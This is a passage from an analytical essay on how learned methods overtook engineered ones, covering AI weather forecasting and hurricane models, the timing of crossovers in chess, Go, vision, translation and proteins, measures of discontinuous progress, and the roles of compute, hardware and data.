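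The learned methods also fitted the existing tests without any change to the rules. ImageNet scored programs on labels, which is what a classification network produces, and it didn't penalise slow programs as a chess clock does. Object detection is the best evidence for this explanation, because it was tested in the same contest and year as classification, with many of the same teams. In 2013, networks that easily won at classification lost to SIFT at detection. Networks won at detection a year later, once researchers had found a way to treat it as classification.

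Speech recognition also had a shared benchmark (Switchboard), large collections of recordings, and an error measure that suited any system, yet hybrids stayed competitive for years after end-to-end systems appeared. The difference may be how much the remaining engineered parts limited accuracy. A pronunciation dictionary is mostly correct, so a speech recogniser loses little accuracy by keeping it. A phrase-based translator assembles sentences from short pieces, which makes it hard to get word order right and to match the endings of words that are far apart. Neural systems were especially good at both. *Fine-grained human evaluation of neural versus phrase-based machine translation* found that a neural system made 54% fewer errors than a phrase-based one when translating from English into Croatian, a language with many word endings. Adding a better network to the phrase-based system could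 correct only some of those errors, because the system still had to build its translation from phrases.

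## How far have learned models replaced physical simulation in weather forecasting?

Weather forecasting is still moving from physical simulation to learned models. Learned models now beat physical simulations of the global atmosphere on most measures, and the main European and US forecasting centres have run them daily since 2025. Both centres still run their simulations, which the learned models depend on. The evidence on forecast accuracy is unusually good because forecasters can check every prediction against the weather within days.

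### How a physical forecast works

Numerical weather prediction, the engineered method, has been the main forecasting tool since the 1950s. Many meteorologists regard the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) as the best example.

According to ECMWF (2025), the starting state of each forecast draws on around 60 million observations from satellites, aircraft, ships, buoys and ground stations.

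Observations have errors and leave large gaps, so the next step, *data assimilation*, combines them with a recent short forecast. Suppose the forecast for a town is 20°C with a typical error of 2°C, and a thermometer there reads 22°C with a typical error of 1°C. The best estimate is 21.6°C, closer to the more reliable figure. Data assimilation does this for the whole atmosphere at once, and the result is called an *analysis*.

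The program then divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves the equations for how air, heat and moisture move. The IFS grid has 137 levels, with points about 9 km apart. Each step covers seven and a half minutes, so a 15-day forecast takes 2,880 steps. Individual clouds and gusts are too small for the grid, so people have written approximate rules for their effects.

Small errors in the starting state grow, so forecasters also run an *ensemble*, a set of perhaps 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states. If it rains in 15 of the 50, the chance of rain is about 30%.

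### How a learned model makes a forecast

Learned models usually replace only the third step, the simulation. They train on a *reanalysis*, which researchers produce by running data assimilation over decades of old observations. The usual one, ECMWF's ERA5, gives the hourly state of the atmosphere. The model learns to predict a later state from an earlier one. To forecast further ahead, it takes its own prediction as the next input.

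ECMWF's learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), forecasts six hours at a time, so a 15-day forecast takes 60 steps. Lang and Magnusson, in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, describe its ensemble version, which has 229 million weights. ECMWF trained it on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017, then on analyses from its own daily forecasts from 2016 to 2023. The model has no built-in equations of motion, but a physical model helped produce all its training data.

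The first learned models minimised the squared error of a single forecast, which made their output too smooth. Suppose a heatwave is equally likely to bring 34°C or 40°C. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 37°C, even if 37°C is unlikely.

The AIFS ensemble avoids this with a different training score. It makes two forecasts, x₁ and x₂, from the same data but with different random noise, and compares both with the outcome y. The score is a version of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which in a simple form is:

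score = (|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) / 2 − |x₁ − x₂| / 2

Lower scores are better. If the outcome is 20°C, two forecasts of 18°C score 2, while forecasts of 18°C and 23°C score 0. The second term rewards variety, but forecasts that vary too much often both land far from the outcome on the same side, which raises the score.

### From experiments to daily use

*Modelling and monitoring the Earth System* (Chantry, 2026) gives a short history of the field from ECMWF's perspective, and most of the dates below come from it. The last date comes from the *Change Log* of NOAA, the US agency responsible for weather forecasting.

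| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2018 | ECMWF and others explore the idea |
| February 2022 | Ryan Keisler's network competes with the main US physical model; NVIDIA's FourCastNet runs about 10,000 times as fast as the IFS |
| November 2022 | Huawei's Pangu-Weather predicts tropical cyclone tracks more accurately than the IFS |
| December 2022 | DeepMind's GraphCast performs about as well as the IFS on many variables |
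| December 2023 | DeepMind's GenCast, a learned ensemble, outperforms ECMWF's physical ensemble |
| February 2025 | ECMWF puts the single-forecast AIFS into operation |
| July 2025 | ECMWF puts the AIFS ensemble into operation |
| December 2025 | NOAA puts its learned model, AIGFS, into operation |

Parity therefore came in 2022 for single forecasts and in 2023 for ensembles, and deployment followed about two years later.

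According to Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025*, the AIFS typically has 5–15% lower errors than the IFS in the medium range (up to 15 days ahead). For rain and snow the improvement is about 10%, so forecasts stay equally good for another half a day to a day. The AIFS also uses about a thousandth as much energy per forecast, not counting data assimilation, which ECMWF has to run for both models.

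NOAA built its learned forecasting model, AIGFS, by training GraphCast further on NOAA's own analyses. *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports that AIGFS is generally more accurate than NOAA's physical model and uses about 0.3% of the computing resources, though it runs on a coarser grid.

Physical forecasting has also improved. An IFS upgrade in November 2024 improved ECMWF's ensemble forecasts of the upper air more than any other upgrade since 2011. It also reduced the number of large errors in near-surface temperature and wind by about 10% in the northern mid-latitudes and beyond. The AIFS was still ahead on most measures. Both models start from the same analysis, so better data assimilation should help both.

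### Hurricanes

Learned models differ most from one another in forecasting tropical cyclones. Large-scale winds steer a storm, so a coarse global model can predict its track. Its strength depends on much smaller processes around its core, and forecasters have relied on fine-grained regional simulations to predict it.

The AIFS predicts storm tracks better than the IFS but underestimates the storms' intensity. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that the AIFS's intensity forecasts in the 2025 season were worse than a simple forecast based on past averages. In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a correction that cut the error to about a third of its previous size in tests on 2025 storms. So far the correction applies only to the single forecast, not the ensemble.

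Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes a model that predicts both track and intensity well. On storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts were about as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts, a gain that had previously taken about a decade. Its input data has a resolution of 28 km, about the same as the AIFS, so a coarse grid alone can't explain the AIFS's weak storms. DeepMind also trained its model on records of nearly 5,000 past storms, which probably helped. The company says it doesn't fully understand why the model is so accurate at this resolution.

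The US National Hurricane Center worked with DeepMind on the model and began using it as guidance in 2025. That year its Atlantic track forecasts were the most accurate, and the Center's official forecasts came second, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). It also beat the official intensity forecast at most lead times. From the start of the 2026 season to 6 September, its track errors in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific were up to 30% smaller than the official ones at five days. Its intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones, but an older tool that averages several models and corrects their biases did best on intensity.

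Official forecasters can see DeepMind's output before they issue their own forecasts, so these comparisons don't compare learned models with independent human expertise. The Center also gives up some accuracy for consistency, because a track forecast that swings back and forth every six hours makes it hard to decide on an evacuation. DeepMind had the smallest track errors for Hurricane Lowell, which passed Hawaii in September 2026, but its forecasts jumped around far more than the official ones.

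In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says the official forecast is more skilful than any single model. The 2025 track results contradict this, at least for that season. He argues more convincingly that physical and learned models make different kinds of errors, so forecasters learn more from having both.

### Wind near the ground

Physical models still tend to do better on wind 10 metres above the ground. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, compared ECMWF's learned ensemble, the AIFS, with its physical one, the IFS, at 9,246 weather stations, using forecasts from July to November 2025. The AIFS's wind forecasts were about 4% worse than the IFS's on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) at every lead time from one to 15 days.

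Kocsis and Baran easily removed much of this gap by adjusting each ensemble based on its errors over the previous 60 days. With the better of their two methods, the IFS kept a significant lead only for the first four days and on day 15. Before correction, both ensembles had done worse than a forecast based on each station's 50 most recent observations, so the original 4% gap was between two poor forecasts of local wind. The IFS's finer grid may explain part of that gap, since both systems' forecasts were taken from the grid point nearest each station.

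ECMWF's advisory committee had instead concluded in October 2025 that the AIFS led on 10-metre wind, especially over Europe, with larger benefits over flat terrain. But Lang and Magnusson also found the physical ensemble better when they checked it against station observations. Kocsis and Baran's result covers only a few months, and ECMWF upgraded both systems in May 2026.

### Record-breaking weather

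A learned model might fail on weather more extreme than anything in its training data. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, using cases from 2018 and 2020 in which temperature or wind at a grid point broke the 1979–2017 record for that calendar month. The 2020 cases included 162,751 heat records.

Across all weather in 2020, most of the learned models had smaller temperature errors than ECMWF's single high-resolution physical forecast. For record-breaking events, however, the physical forecast was better at almost every lead time. The further a heat record exceeded the previous one, the more the learned models underestimated it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that learned models have a systematic problem with extrapolation.

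*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) argues that the comparison was unfair because the learned models in it made single forecasts, and most such models aim at an average of the possible outcomes. In the earlier example, if the old record is 38°C, the 37°C forecast shows no new record, even though one is as likely as not. A single physical run doesn't average, so it might show 40°C.

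Wessel and colleagues compared ensemble forecasts of record heat over land in 2022. They measured the squared gap between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome (1 if a record was set, 0 if not). Three days ahead, this error was 24% lower for DeepMind's WeatherNext 2 than for the physical ensemble, and 21% lower for a version of GenCast. Depending on lead time, 39–45% of records were hotter than every forecast in the physical ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2.

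The result depends partly on which data the forecasts are checked against. Wessel and colleagues first used the analyses from which ECMWF starts its forecasts. These contained about 796,000 records and ERA5 contained about 623,000, but only 317,000 appeared in both. Against ERA5, the learned ensembles' advantage was inconsistent. Against 5,778 weather stations, they led again, but by smaller margins (7–10% at three days).

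Which model does better also depends on the score. Zhang also co-wrote *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compares single forecasts under several scores. The physical model tends to do better when the score covers only cases in which a record fell. Such a score leaves out false alarms, so it favours any model that predicts records often. Learned models generally do better on scores that also count false alarms. Zhang and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection by also examining cases in which the forecast itself exceeded the record, and the physical model still did better.

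Biegert and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to calibration. The learned models distinguish risky situations from ordinary ones about as well as the physical model does, but their forecasts of extremes are too mild. A statistical correction can fix much of that, as ECMWF's correction for cyclones suggests. The evidence now favours learned ensembles for record heat, but it covers only one year and one variable, so it doesn't show whether they are also better for extreme wind or rain.

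### Hybrids of physics and learning

The simplest hybrid systems pool forecasts from physical and learned models. NOAA's HGEFS combines 31 members from a physical ensemble with 31 from a learned one, and Wang and colleagues report that it beats both across all major atmospheric variables. Averaging helps because the two ensembles make different errors. If two forecasts had equally large but unrelated errors, averaging them would reduce the typical error by about 29%. Pooling can also carry one ensemble's weakness into the combined forecast. For example, HGEFS predicts hurricane intensity less well than the physical ensemble alone.

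*Spectral nudging* divides the work by scale instead. Polichtchouk, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging*, first run a learned ensemble, then pull the large-scale patterns of the IFS ensemble towards it. They treat each field as a sum of waves and nudge only those longer than about 2,000 km. For each of these waves, the simulation follows the rule:

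rate of change of X = physics − (X − X_learned) / 12 hours

X is the wave's strength in the physical simulation, and X_learned is its strength in the learned forecast. If the last term acted alone and X_learned stayed fixed, it would close about 63% of the gap between X and X_learned in 12 hours. The physical equations still govern everything at smaller scales, including a cyclone's core. Polichtchouk and colleagues pair each physical ensemble member with its own learned forecast to preserve the ensemble's variety.

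They ran 207 forecasts between October 2025 and May 2026. In the tropics, the hybrid's forecasts stayed useful for up to two days longer than those of the physical ensemble, and elsewhere for about half a day longer. Nudging increased the compute needed for the simulation by about 9%. The learned forecasts used for nudging took little compute, with a coarse grid of about 120 km. The table compares the physical ensemble, the hybrid and the AIFS ensemble in daily use.

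| Forecast | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature and wind in the upper air | Learned and hybrid, nearly equal | Physical |
| Temperature near the ground | Learned | Physical, just behind the hybrid |
| Wind near the ground | Hybrid | Learned |
| Cyclone position | Learned | Physical |
| Cyclone strength | Physical and hybrid, nearly equal | Learned |
| Frequency of very heavy rain | Physical and hybrid, nearly equal | Learned |

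The hybrid adds the least where the learned model already performs best. It suits users who need fine detail and the full range of IFS products as well as good large-scale forecasts.

### Which parts have crossed over

| Part of forecasting | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Processing observations | Engineered systems serve both kinds of model |
| Data assimilation | Physical; a learned alternative is a prototype |
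| Global forecasts up to 15 days | Learned models in daily use and ahead on most measures |
| Cyclone tracks | Learned models ahead |
| Cyclone strength | DeepMind's model competitive; the AIFS ensemble still too weak |
| Fine local detail | Physical models ahead at ECMWF |
| Forecasts up to six weeks ahead | Learned forecasts experimental at ECMWF |

Neither ECMWF nor NOAA has stopped using physical models. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* calls the physical model "indispensable" for fine detail and for processes that link the atmosphere with other parts of the Earth system. Learned models are starting to cover those links too. ECMWF's *Bringing the surface ocean into the AIFS* (2026) describes a prototype that forecasts the atmosphere, waves, sea ice and surface ocean together.

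A bigger obstacle is that the AIFS cannot run without the physical system, which supplies its starting state every six hours. ECMWF would have to replace data assimilation before it could retire that system, whereas Stockfish's developers could delete the hand-written evaluation because the network no longer depended on it.

### Forecasting straight from observations

ECMWF is trying to forecast directly from observations with AI-DOP, short for "direct observation prediction". ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (November 2026) reports that the system now runs in real time. AI-DOP is a version of the AIFS trained only on gridded observations, without any reanalysis. To start a forecast, it processes the latest 30 hours of observations in five six-hour windows and builds an internal representation of the atmosphere, which it uses to predict future observations.

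Because AI-DOP skips the analysis, it can produce a forecast within minutes of the latest observations arriving, and ECMWF says hourly or even half-hourly updates are possible in principle. But real-time data is harder to work with than the tidy archives used in earlier experiments, because some observations arrive late, contain errors or don't arrive at all.

AI-DOP is still a prototype and uses only some of the available observations. ECMWF runs one version on a grid of about 100 km and another on a grid of about 30 km, the same as the AIFS. Both versions receive their observations through the engineered system that also supplies observations to the physical model.

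## How long did incumbents hold out, and how sudden was the switch?

In six of the seven fields, learned methods took 14 to 32 years to get from an early attempt to parity with the incumbent. Developers then dropped the engineered part within about six years, and sometimes at once. In weather forecasting, learned models reached parity after only four years, but nobody has yet retired the physical models.

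These figures depend on how the milestones are defined. In the table, a first attempt is an early neural network applied to some version of the task, even a much simpler one. There may have been earlier attempts, so the real waits could be longer. Parity is the first year in which a fully learned system equalled the best engineered or hybrid system. Removal is the year developers dropped the engineered part from the leading system or, in fields with a public contest, the year most leading entries did without it. The hybrid phase runs from the first leading system that combined learned and engineered methods until removal.

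| Field | First attempt to parity | Parity to removal | Hybrid phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (evaluation) | 22 years (about 1995–2017) | 6 years (2017–2023) | 3 years (2020–2023) |
| Go (evaluation) | 16 years (2001–2017) | 0 years (2017) | 2 years (2015–2017) |
| Speech (scoring of sounds) | 21 years (about 1990–2011) | 5 years (2011–2016) | No clear dates |
| Speech (whole recogniser) | Over 5 years (2014 to after 2019) | Hybrids still in research use in 2025 | Almost 30 years by 2019 |
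| Image classification | 14 years (1998–2012) | 2 years (2012–2014) | 1 year (2013–2014) |
| Translation | About 20 years (1990s–2016) | 1 year (2016–2017) | 3 years (2014–2017) |
| Protein structure | 32 years (1988–2020) | 0 years (2020) | 4 years (2016–2020) |
| Weather (global forecasts) | 4 years (2018–2022) | Not removed | Under way since 2025 |

Speech has two rows because neural networks replaced its parts at different times. Its 30-year hybrid phase is "hybrid" in the looser sense that speech researchers use. The table omits the earlier switch from hand-written rules to statistical models because the tests changed too much for anyone to date when the models matched the rules.

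The time to parity depends most on the choice of starting point. The protein network of 1988 only sorted amino acids into three classes, and the translation networks of the 1990s had tiny vocabularies. If we count from the University of Montreal's neural entry in the 2015 translation contest, neural translation took one year to reach parity instead of about twenty. For image classification on ImageNet, parity can't have taken more than two years, since the challenge only began in 2010.

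The date of parity also changes if hybrid systems count. Go then reached parity in 2015, when AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, and protein structure prediction did so by 2018 at the latest, when the first AlphaFold led on hard proteins. In chess, the odd conditions of AlphaZero's match are a reason to date parity later. If it came in August 2020, when the neural network version did better in Stockfish's own tests, then Stockfish removed its handcrafted evaluation three years after parity instead of six.

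Incumbents look more durable if we count from when they were first built. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, Alan Turing published a program in 1951 that could play a full game of chess. That was 66 years before AlphaZero. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates the first Go program to 1968, and estimates that programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner level to beating the best humans. Physical weather forecasting goes back to the 1950s, yet learned models caught up with it fastest once people seriously tried. They also started late, when other fields had already worked out how to train large networks. These cases are few, but they suggest that an incumbent's age is a poor guide to how much longer it will last.

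### Counting a jump in years of progress

A crossover can take decades and still produce a sudden jump in a field's best results. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, measures such jumps by comparing each new result with the trend before it. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. At the old rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the invention arrived 95 years early.

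AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a jump of more than 100 years large. It calls a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new result plainly departs from it.

For AlexNet, the earlier trend comes from the winning error rates in 2010 (28.2%) and 2011 (25.8%). AlexNet's error rate was 16.4%. The calculation can use the error rate, its logarithm, or its reciprocal.

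| Measure | Change, 2010–2011 | Change, 2011–2012 | Years of progress made in 2012 | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 2.4 points | 9.4 points | 3.9 | About 3 |
| Logarithm (base 2) | 0.128 | 0.654 | 5.1 | About 4 |
| Inverse | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6.7 | About 6 |

AI Impacts prefers the last two measures because a percentage point is probably harder to gain when few errors remain. All three results are below ten years, but they all depend on a single earlier improvement. If the 2011 winner had scored 27.0% instead of 25.8%, AlexNet would have been 8 to 14 years ahead, depending on the measure.

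Chess has a much longer record. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs by playing them against one another on standard hardware, and its ratings from 1984 to 2018 contain no jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate. The largest jump, in 2008, was worth four years. A new version of the program Rybka entered the list at the same time as faster test computers, and both seem to have contributed. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* dates what appears to be the same jump to 2007 and estimates it at a little over five years. Even with good data, the measured size of a jump depends somewhat on how people draw the earlier trend.

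These ratings stop before Stockfish adopted its network in 2020. Copeland estimated that the network added roughly two years of normal progress, which suggests a jump of two years at most. That is half the size of the 2008 jump, which came from faster computers and a program with a hand-written evaluation function.

AI Impacts also studied 38 trends in ships, bridges, explosives and other technologies, and 20 of them had at least one jump of ten years or more. Only ten events caused jumps that were both robust and longer than a century, among them the first nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) puts the rate of these jumps at about 0.1% per trend per year, though they account for about 14% of the progress in an average trend. The group picked trends that seemed likely to jump, so a typical technology probably jumps less often.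 Neither of the two AI trends, chess and image recognition, had a jump of ten years or more.

### How far ahead of the trend was AlphaGo?

AI Impacts has not measured Go in this way. A detailed estimate comes from a dispute between two AI safety researchers over whether AI will transform the world gradually, as Paul Christiano expects, or abruptly, as Eliezer Yudkowsky expects. Both used past crossovers as evidence. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the dispute, notes that each side could find cases to suit it. Christiano preferred chess programs, which improved steadily, and Yudkowsky preferred AlphaGo and AlphaFold.

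In a September 2021 discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano measured progress in Go by stones, the head start a weaker player gets, and took one stone to be worth about 230 Elo. Go programs had gained about one stone a year since 1980. The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of 2012, and one of those stones came from extra computing during play. By this count, AlphaGo was close to the trend.

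AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 version, was about eight stones stronger again. Christiano first estimated that it was five or six years ahead of schedule. Yudkowsky objected that Elo was the obvious measure, and that someone might have chosen stones in hindsight because they made the history look predictable. Christiano replied that he was using "stone" only as a name for a fixed Elo gap, and that his graph of earlier progress dated from 2014, before AlphaGo.

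Christiano then repeated the calculation using Elo ratings and found a larger jump. AlphaGo Zero was rated about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012, and earlier progress had been about 200 points a year. That makes 16 years of progress in five, or 11 years ahead of the earlier trend. Better hardware accounted for at least two of those 11 years, and ratings from self-play tend to exaggerate gaps between strong programs. These corrections suggested a lead of seven to nine years, but Christiano's best guess was ten. He also conceded that he had understated how much of the gain came by the time AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

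So even by the sceptic's estimate, Go was a larger jump than AlexNet or Stockfish's network, and about large enough for AI Impacts to call it moderate. The estimate is one person's rough calculation, and Yudkowsky doubted its starting point. He suspected that the programs of 2012 had reached their high amateur ranks under narrow conditions, such as fast games, and the jump was larger if they were weaker than those ranks suggest.

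### Does extra effort explain the jumps?

In an earlier conversation, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued about what causes such leaps. Christiano argued that little money had gone into Go programs, so one programmer working alone could hold the record until a large laboratory took an interest. DeepMind then found easy improvements that nobody had made. He expects fewer such leaps in a rich industry, where competitors have already made the easy improvements.

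AI Impacts' wider data gives some support to Christiano's explanation. Trends in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. People may make a ship larger for many reasons, but they rarely work on increasing size alone for decades. This evidence is only indirect, though, because Grace lists the effect of effort on jumps as an open question. AlexNet fits the explanation less well, because three university researchers built it for a contest that other groups were also trying to win.

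Yudkowsky mainly argues that a small advance in technology can produce a large jump in performance. He says AlphaGo added little to existing AI techniques yet broke the trend in Go performance, and that none of its technical forerunners played nearly as well. He also cites AlphaFold 2, which shocked protein researchers even after the first AlphaFold had surprised them two years earlier.

Christiano replied that he didn't know how many people worked on protein structure, and guessed that AlphaFold 2 had little value. This is a weak answer, because research groups had been competing in CASP since 1994. He could have made a better argument from the CASP scores. For proteins without a usable template, the best average GDT rose from about 53 in 2016 to 66 in 2018, a gain of 13 points. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 usually scored above 80 on the hardest proteins, a further gain of 14 points or somewhat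 more. The two groups of proteins don't match exactly, but AlphaFold 2 looks only a little ahead of the trend that began in 2016, though far ahead of the slow progress of the previous twenty years.

Grace found that jumps often mark the start of faster growth. In 14 of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, a jump coincided with such a change. Someone who had seen the 2018 results and expected the new pace to continue would have come close to predicting AlphaFold 2's score, but would have based the prediction on only one two-year interval.

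### New methods that start out worse

*Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* restates the disagreement as whether most improvement comes from existing systems moving along their own curves or from new systems arriving on steeper ones. Christiano accepts that a new system on a steeper curve could win by a wide margin, but he bets that people usually try the new method when it is still slightly worse than the old one, so that it overtakes by a small step.

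Most of the crossovers support him. NeuroChess lost most of its games to GNU Chess, the early Go networks played at a low level, and Deep Speech did worse than the best hybrids of its time. In weather, Ryan Keisler's network was competitive with the main US model in early 2022, months before other networks caught up with the stronger European model. Image classification is the clearest exception, because AlexNet beat the runner-up by almost ten percentage points. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) finds a similar pattern across technologies. The first version usually has very little practical value, the technology then improves quickly, and lesser-known work often precedes the famous advance. Korzekwa had not rigorously checked how widely this holds.

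Yudkowsky predicted that, however abrupt a change was, people would look back and find forerunners like these. He cares about whether the forerunners had a noticeable effect at the time, and most of them didn't. NeuroChess changed nothing for people who used chess programs, and anyone who followed only the strongest programs had no reason to know about it.

### Why benchmark records may look too smooth

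Researchers' incentives may hide some leaps. Greenblatt's *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks* gives the example of batch normalisation, a method that rescales the signals inside a network during training. Later image networks would do much worse without it, yet the paper that introduced it lowered the record error rate on ImageNet only from 4.94% to 4.82%. Greenblatt argues that its inventors stopped tuning once they had beaten the record, and others then achieved the rest of the gain in small steps. ResNet seems to have been an exception, since its developers easily beat the record by a wide margin.

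If Greenblatt is right, a smooth record is weaker evidence for Christiano's view than it looks, because the ideas behind it may have arrived unevenly. Greenblatt warns that progress may not stay as smooth with much more money and different incentives. One commenter replied that the incentives may not differ much, since many people will still be competing for tiny improvements to a fairly mature technology. Another pointed out that extra points on a curve don't prevent a later jump.

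The timing of tests probably matters too, and may explain some of the difference between fields. A researcher who can publish at any time has good reason to do so as soon as a result beats the record, but a team that enters CASP has to wait for the next round. AlexNet and AlphaFold 2 both appeared in periodic contests, whereas Stockfish's developers test and release small changes all the time.

### Sudden in the record, the method or in use

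A record can jump even when the method behind it improves gradually, if the method first has to pass some other threshold. Grace's example is the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, which was about four times as fast as the fastest passenger liner. The Wright brothers' plane flew at about 30 miles per hour in 1903, and liners reached that speed in 1909, so the plane would have been only six years ahead if it could have crossed. But planes couldn't fly far enough to cross until 1919, and by then they had gradually become much faster.

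In chess, KnightCap's learned evaluation already judged positions well in 1999, but learned evaluation was too slow for Stockfish until NNUE arrived two decades later. The record then rose by only about as much as it normally did in two years. The change was more abrupt for users, who got the network in a single release, Stockfish 12.

A small gain in accuracy can also make a method much more useful. Yudkowsky argues that AlphaFold 2 was accurate enough to start replacing other ways of finding a protein's structure, while the first AlphaFold was not. AlphaFold 2 could therefore have affected laboratories suddenly even if its score was close to the recent trend.

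In hurricane forecasting, accuracy improved faster than forecasters adopted learned methods. DeepMind's model brought a gain in accuracy that had previously taken about a decade. By AI Impacts' method, that could be a jump of nearly ten years, although nobody seems to have fitted the trend. The US National Hurricane Center treats the model as one source of guidance among several, and its forecasters still issue the official forecast.

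## What set the date: compute, data or ideas?

A learned method needs enough compute, enough training data and a workable design before it can overtake an incumbent. If one of the three came last, having more of it sooner would have made the crossover happen earlier. A few researchers have tested this approximately by combining the software of one period with the computers or data of another.

### How closely progress tracks compute

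In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected records of performance and computing power in five fields. For each field, they fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power, then calculated how much of the variation in performance the line accounts for.

| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Share of variation |
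|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo | 49% |
| Weather (NOAA's temperature forecasts) | Error about 0.3°F smaller | 73–94% |
| Protein structure | 6.7 GDT points | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP's offshore wells) | Success rate 43 points higher | 85% |

The protein figure is based on five systems, because almost none of the roughly 200 papers in the review reported how much computing power they used. Fitting the line to the logarithm of Elo instead raises the figure for Go from 49% to 63%.

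These shares probably overstate compute's contribution. Programmers' ideas improved over the same decades as their computers, and a fit that includes only compute attributes to compute the effects of anything that rose alongside it. Thompson and colleagues defend a causal reading by citing experiments in these fields. NOAA, for example, runs a calculation for two hours instead of one to see whether the forecast improves. Such tests show that compute helps, but not that it accounts for nine tenths of the progress.

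The figures for chess and weather are also weak evidence about crossovers, because they mostly describe engineered methods. With more compute, the three-day error of NOAA's physical forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. Cheaper computers would have improved engineered methods sooner too, so learned methods wouldn't necessarily have overtaken them earlier.

### Chess programs on older and newer computers

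Chess allows a more direct test, because old programs still run. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) slowed down Stockfish 8, which has a hand-written evaluation function, until it played at Kasparov's level. It then needed only about as much computing power as an ordinary PC had in 1994, three years before Deep Blue's victory. With better ideas, a PC could therefore have matched a supercomputer. Hippke estimates that these ideas were worth two to three orders of magnitude of compute, or about ten years of hardware progress.

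In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke ran the opposite test. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Good desktop processors became only about eight times as fast in that period, enough to close 30–50% of the rating gap, depending on the rating list. Ideas accounted for the rest, including the neural network that Stockfish adopted in 2020. Hippke tested only very fast games, but the test is still better evidence than the 88% in the table because it varies compute while keeping the program fixed.

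Hippke also found that Leela, with its learned evaluation, reaches about 3000 Elo on a 1990s Pentium. So a home computer of that time could have run a learned program stronger than Kasparov, if someone had supplied the trained network. Training took far more compute, since AlphaZero needed thousands of specialised chips to play its practice games. Stockfish 8, which also didn't exist in the 1990s, reached the same level as Leela with half the compute.

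Faster computers did help learned evaluation indirectly, because searching more positions adds less when a program already searches many. Halving the search from about a million positions per move, roughly what a mid-1990s PC could search in three minutes, lowered the older program Houdini 3's rating by about 115 Elo, while halving Stockfish 8's thinking time on a modern computer lowered its rating by only 14. The exact numbers vary between programs, but a network that halved the search speed, as Stockfish's did in 2020, would have lost much more playing strength to the slowdown in 1995.

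### Graphics processors and the hardware lottery

Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that research ideas often succeed because they suit the available hardware and software rather than because they are better than the alternatives. Her main example is the neural network. Researchers had combined convolutional networks with backpropagation, the standard method for computing how to adjust the weights, by 1989, but most of the field didn't take these networks seriously until about two decades later.

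Ordinary processors (CPUs) are built to run varied instructions mostly in sequence, but a neural network mainly needs huge numbers of identical multiplications, which can run in parallel. Several groups built special chips for neural networks in the late 1980s and 1990s, but they had too few customers to pay for new versions. Graphics processors (GPUs) had enough customers because people bought them for video games, and researchers began using them to train neural networks around 2004. Hooker notes that a Google network used 16,000 CPU cores to learn to recognise cats in 2012, and that a year later another network did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

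Software also mattered. Until the mid-1990s, most AI students learned LISP or Prolog, languages that suit logical rules but make neural networks awkward to write.

Hooker overstates the case when she writes that it "simply wasn't possible" to train networks with several layers on CPUs. LeCun's 1989 network had four layers and trained on a workstation, and Google trained its cat network on CPUs, though at great expense. She also concedes that it is hard to tell how an idea would have fared on different hardware. Her argument is strongest when applied to cost. If the video game industry had wanted parallel chips ten years earlier, many more groups could have afforded to try large networks.

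Available hardware also shaped Stockfish's network, which was designed for the CPUs that its developers and users already had, whereas Leela's was designed for GPUs.

### Datasets that came first

In image recognition, the ImageNet challenge's images were available for two years before a deep network won in 2012. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) reports that nobody entered a deep network in the challenge in 2010 or 2011, and that AlexNet was the only one entered in 2012. GPU training was available too, but AlexNet also relied on dropout, a new training method that randomly switches off parts of the network so that it can't depend too heavily on any of them.

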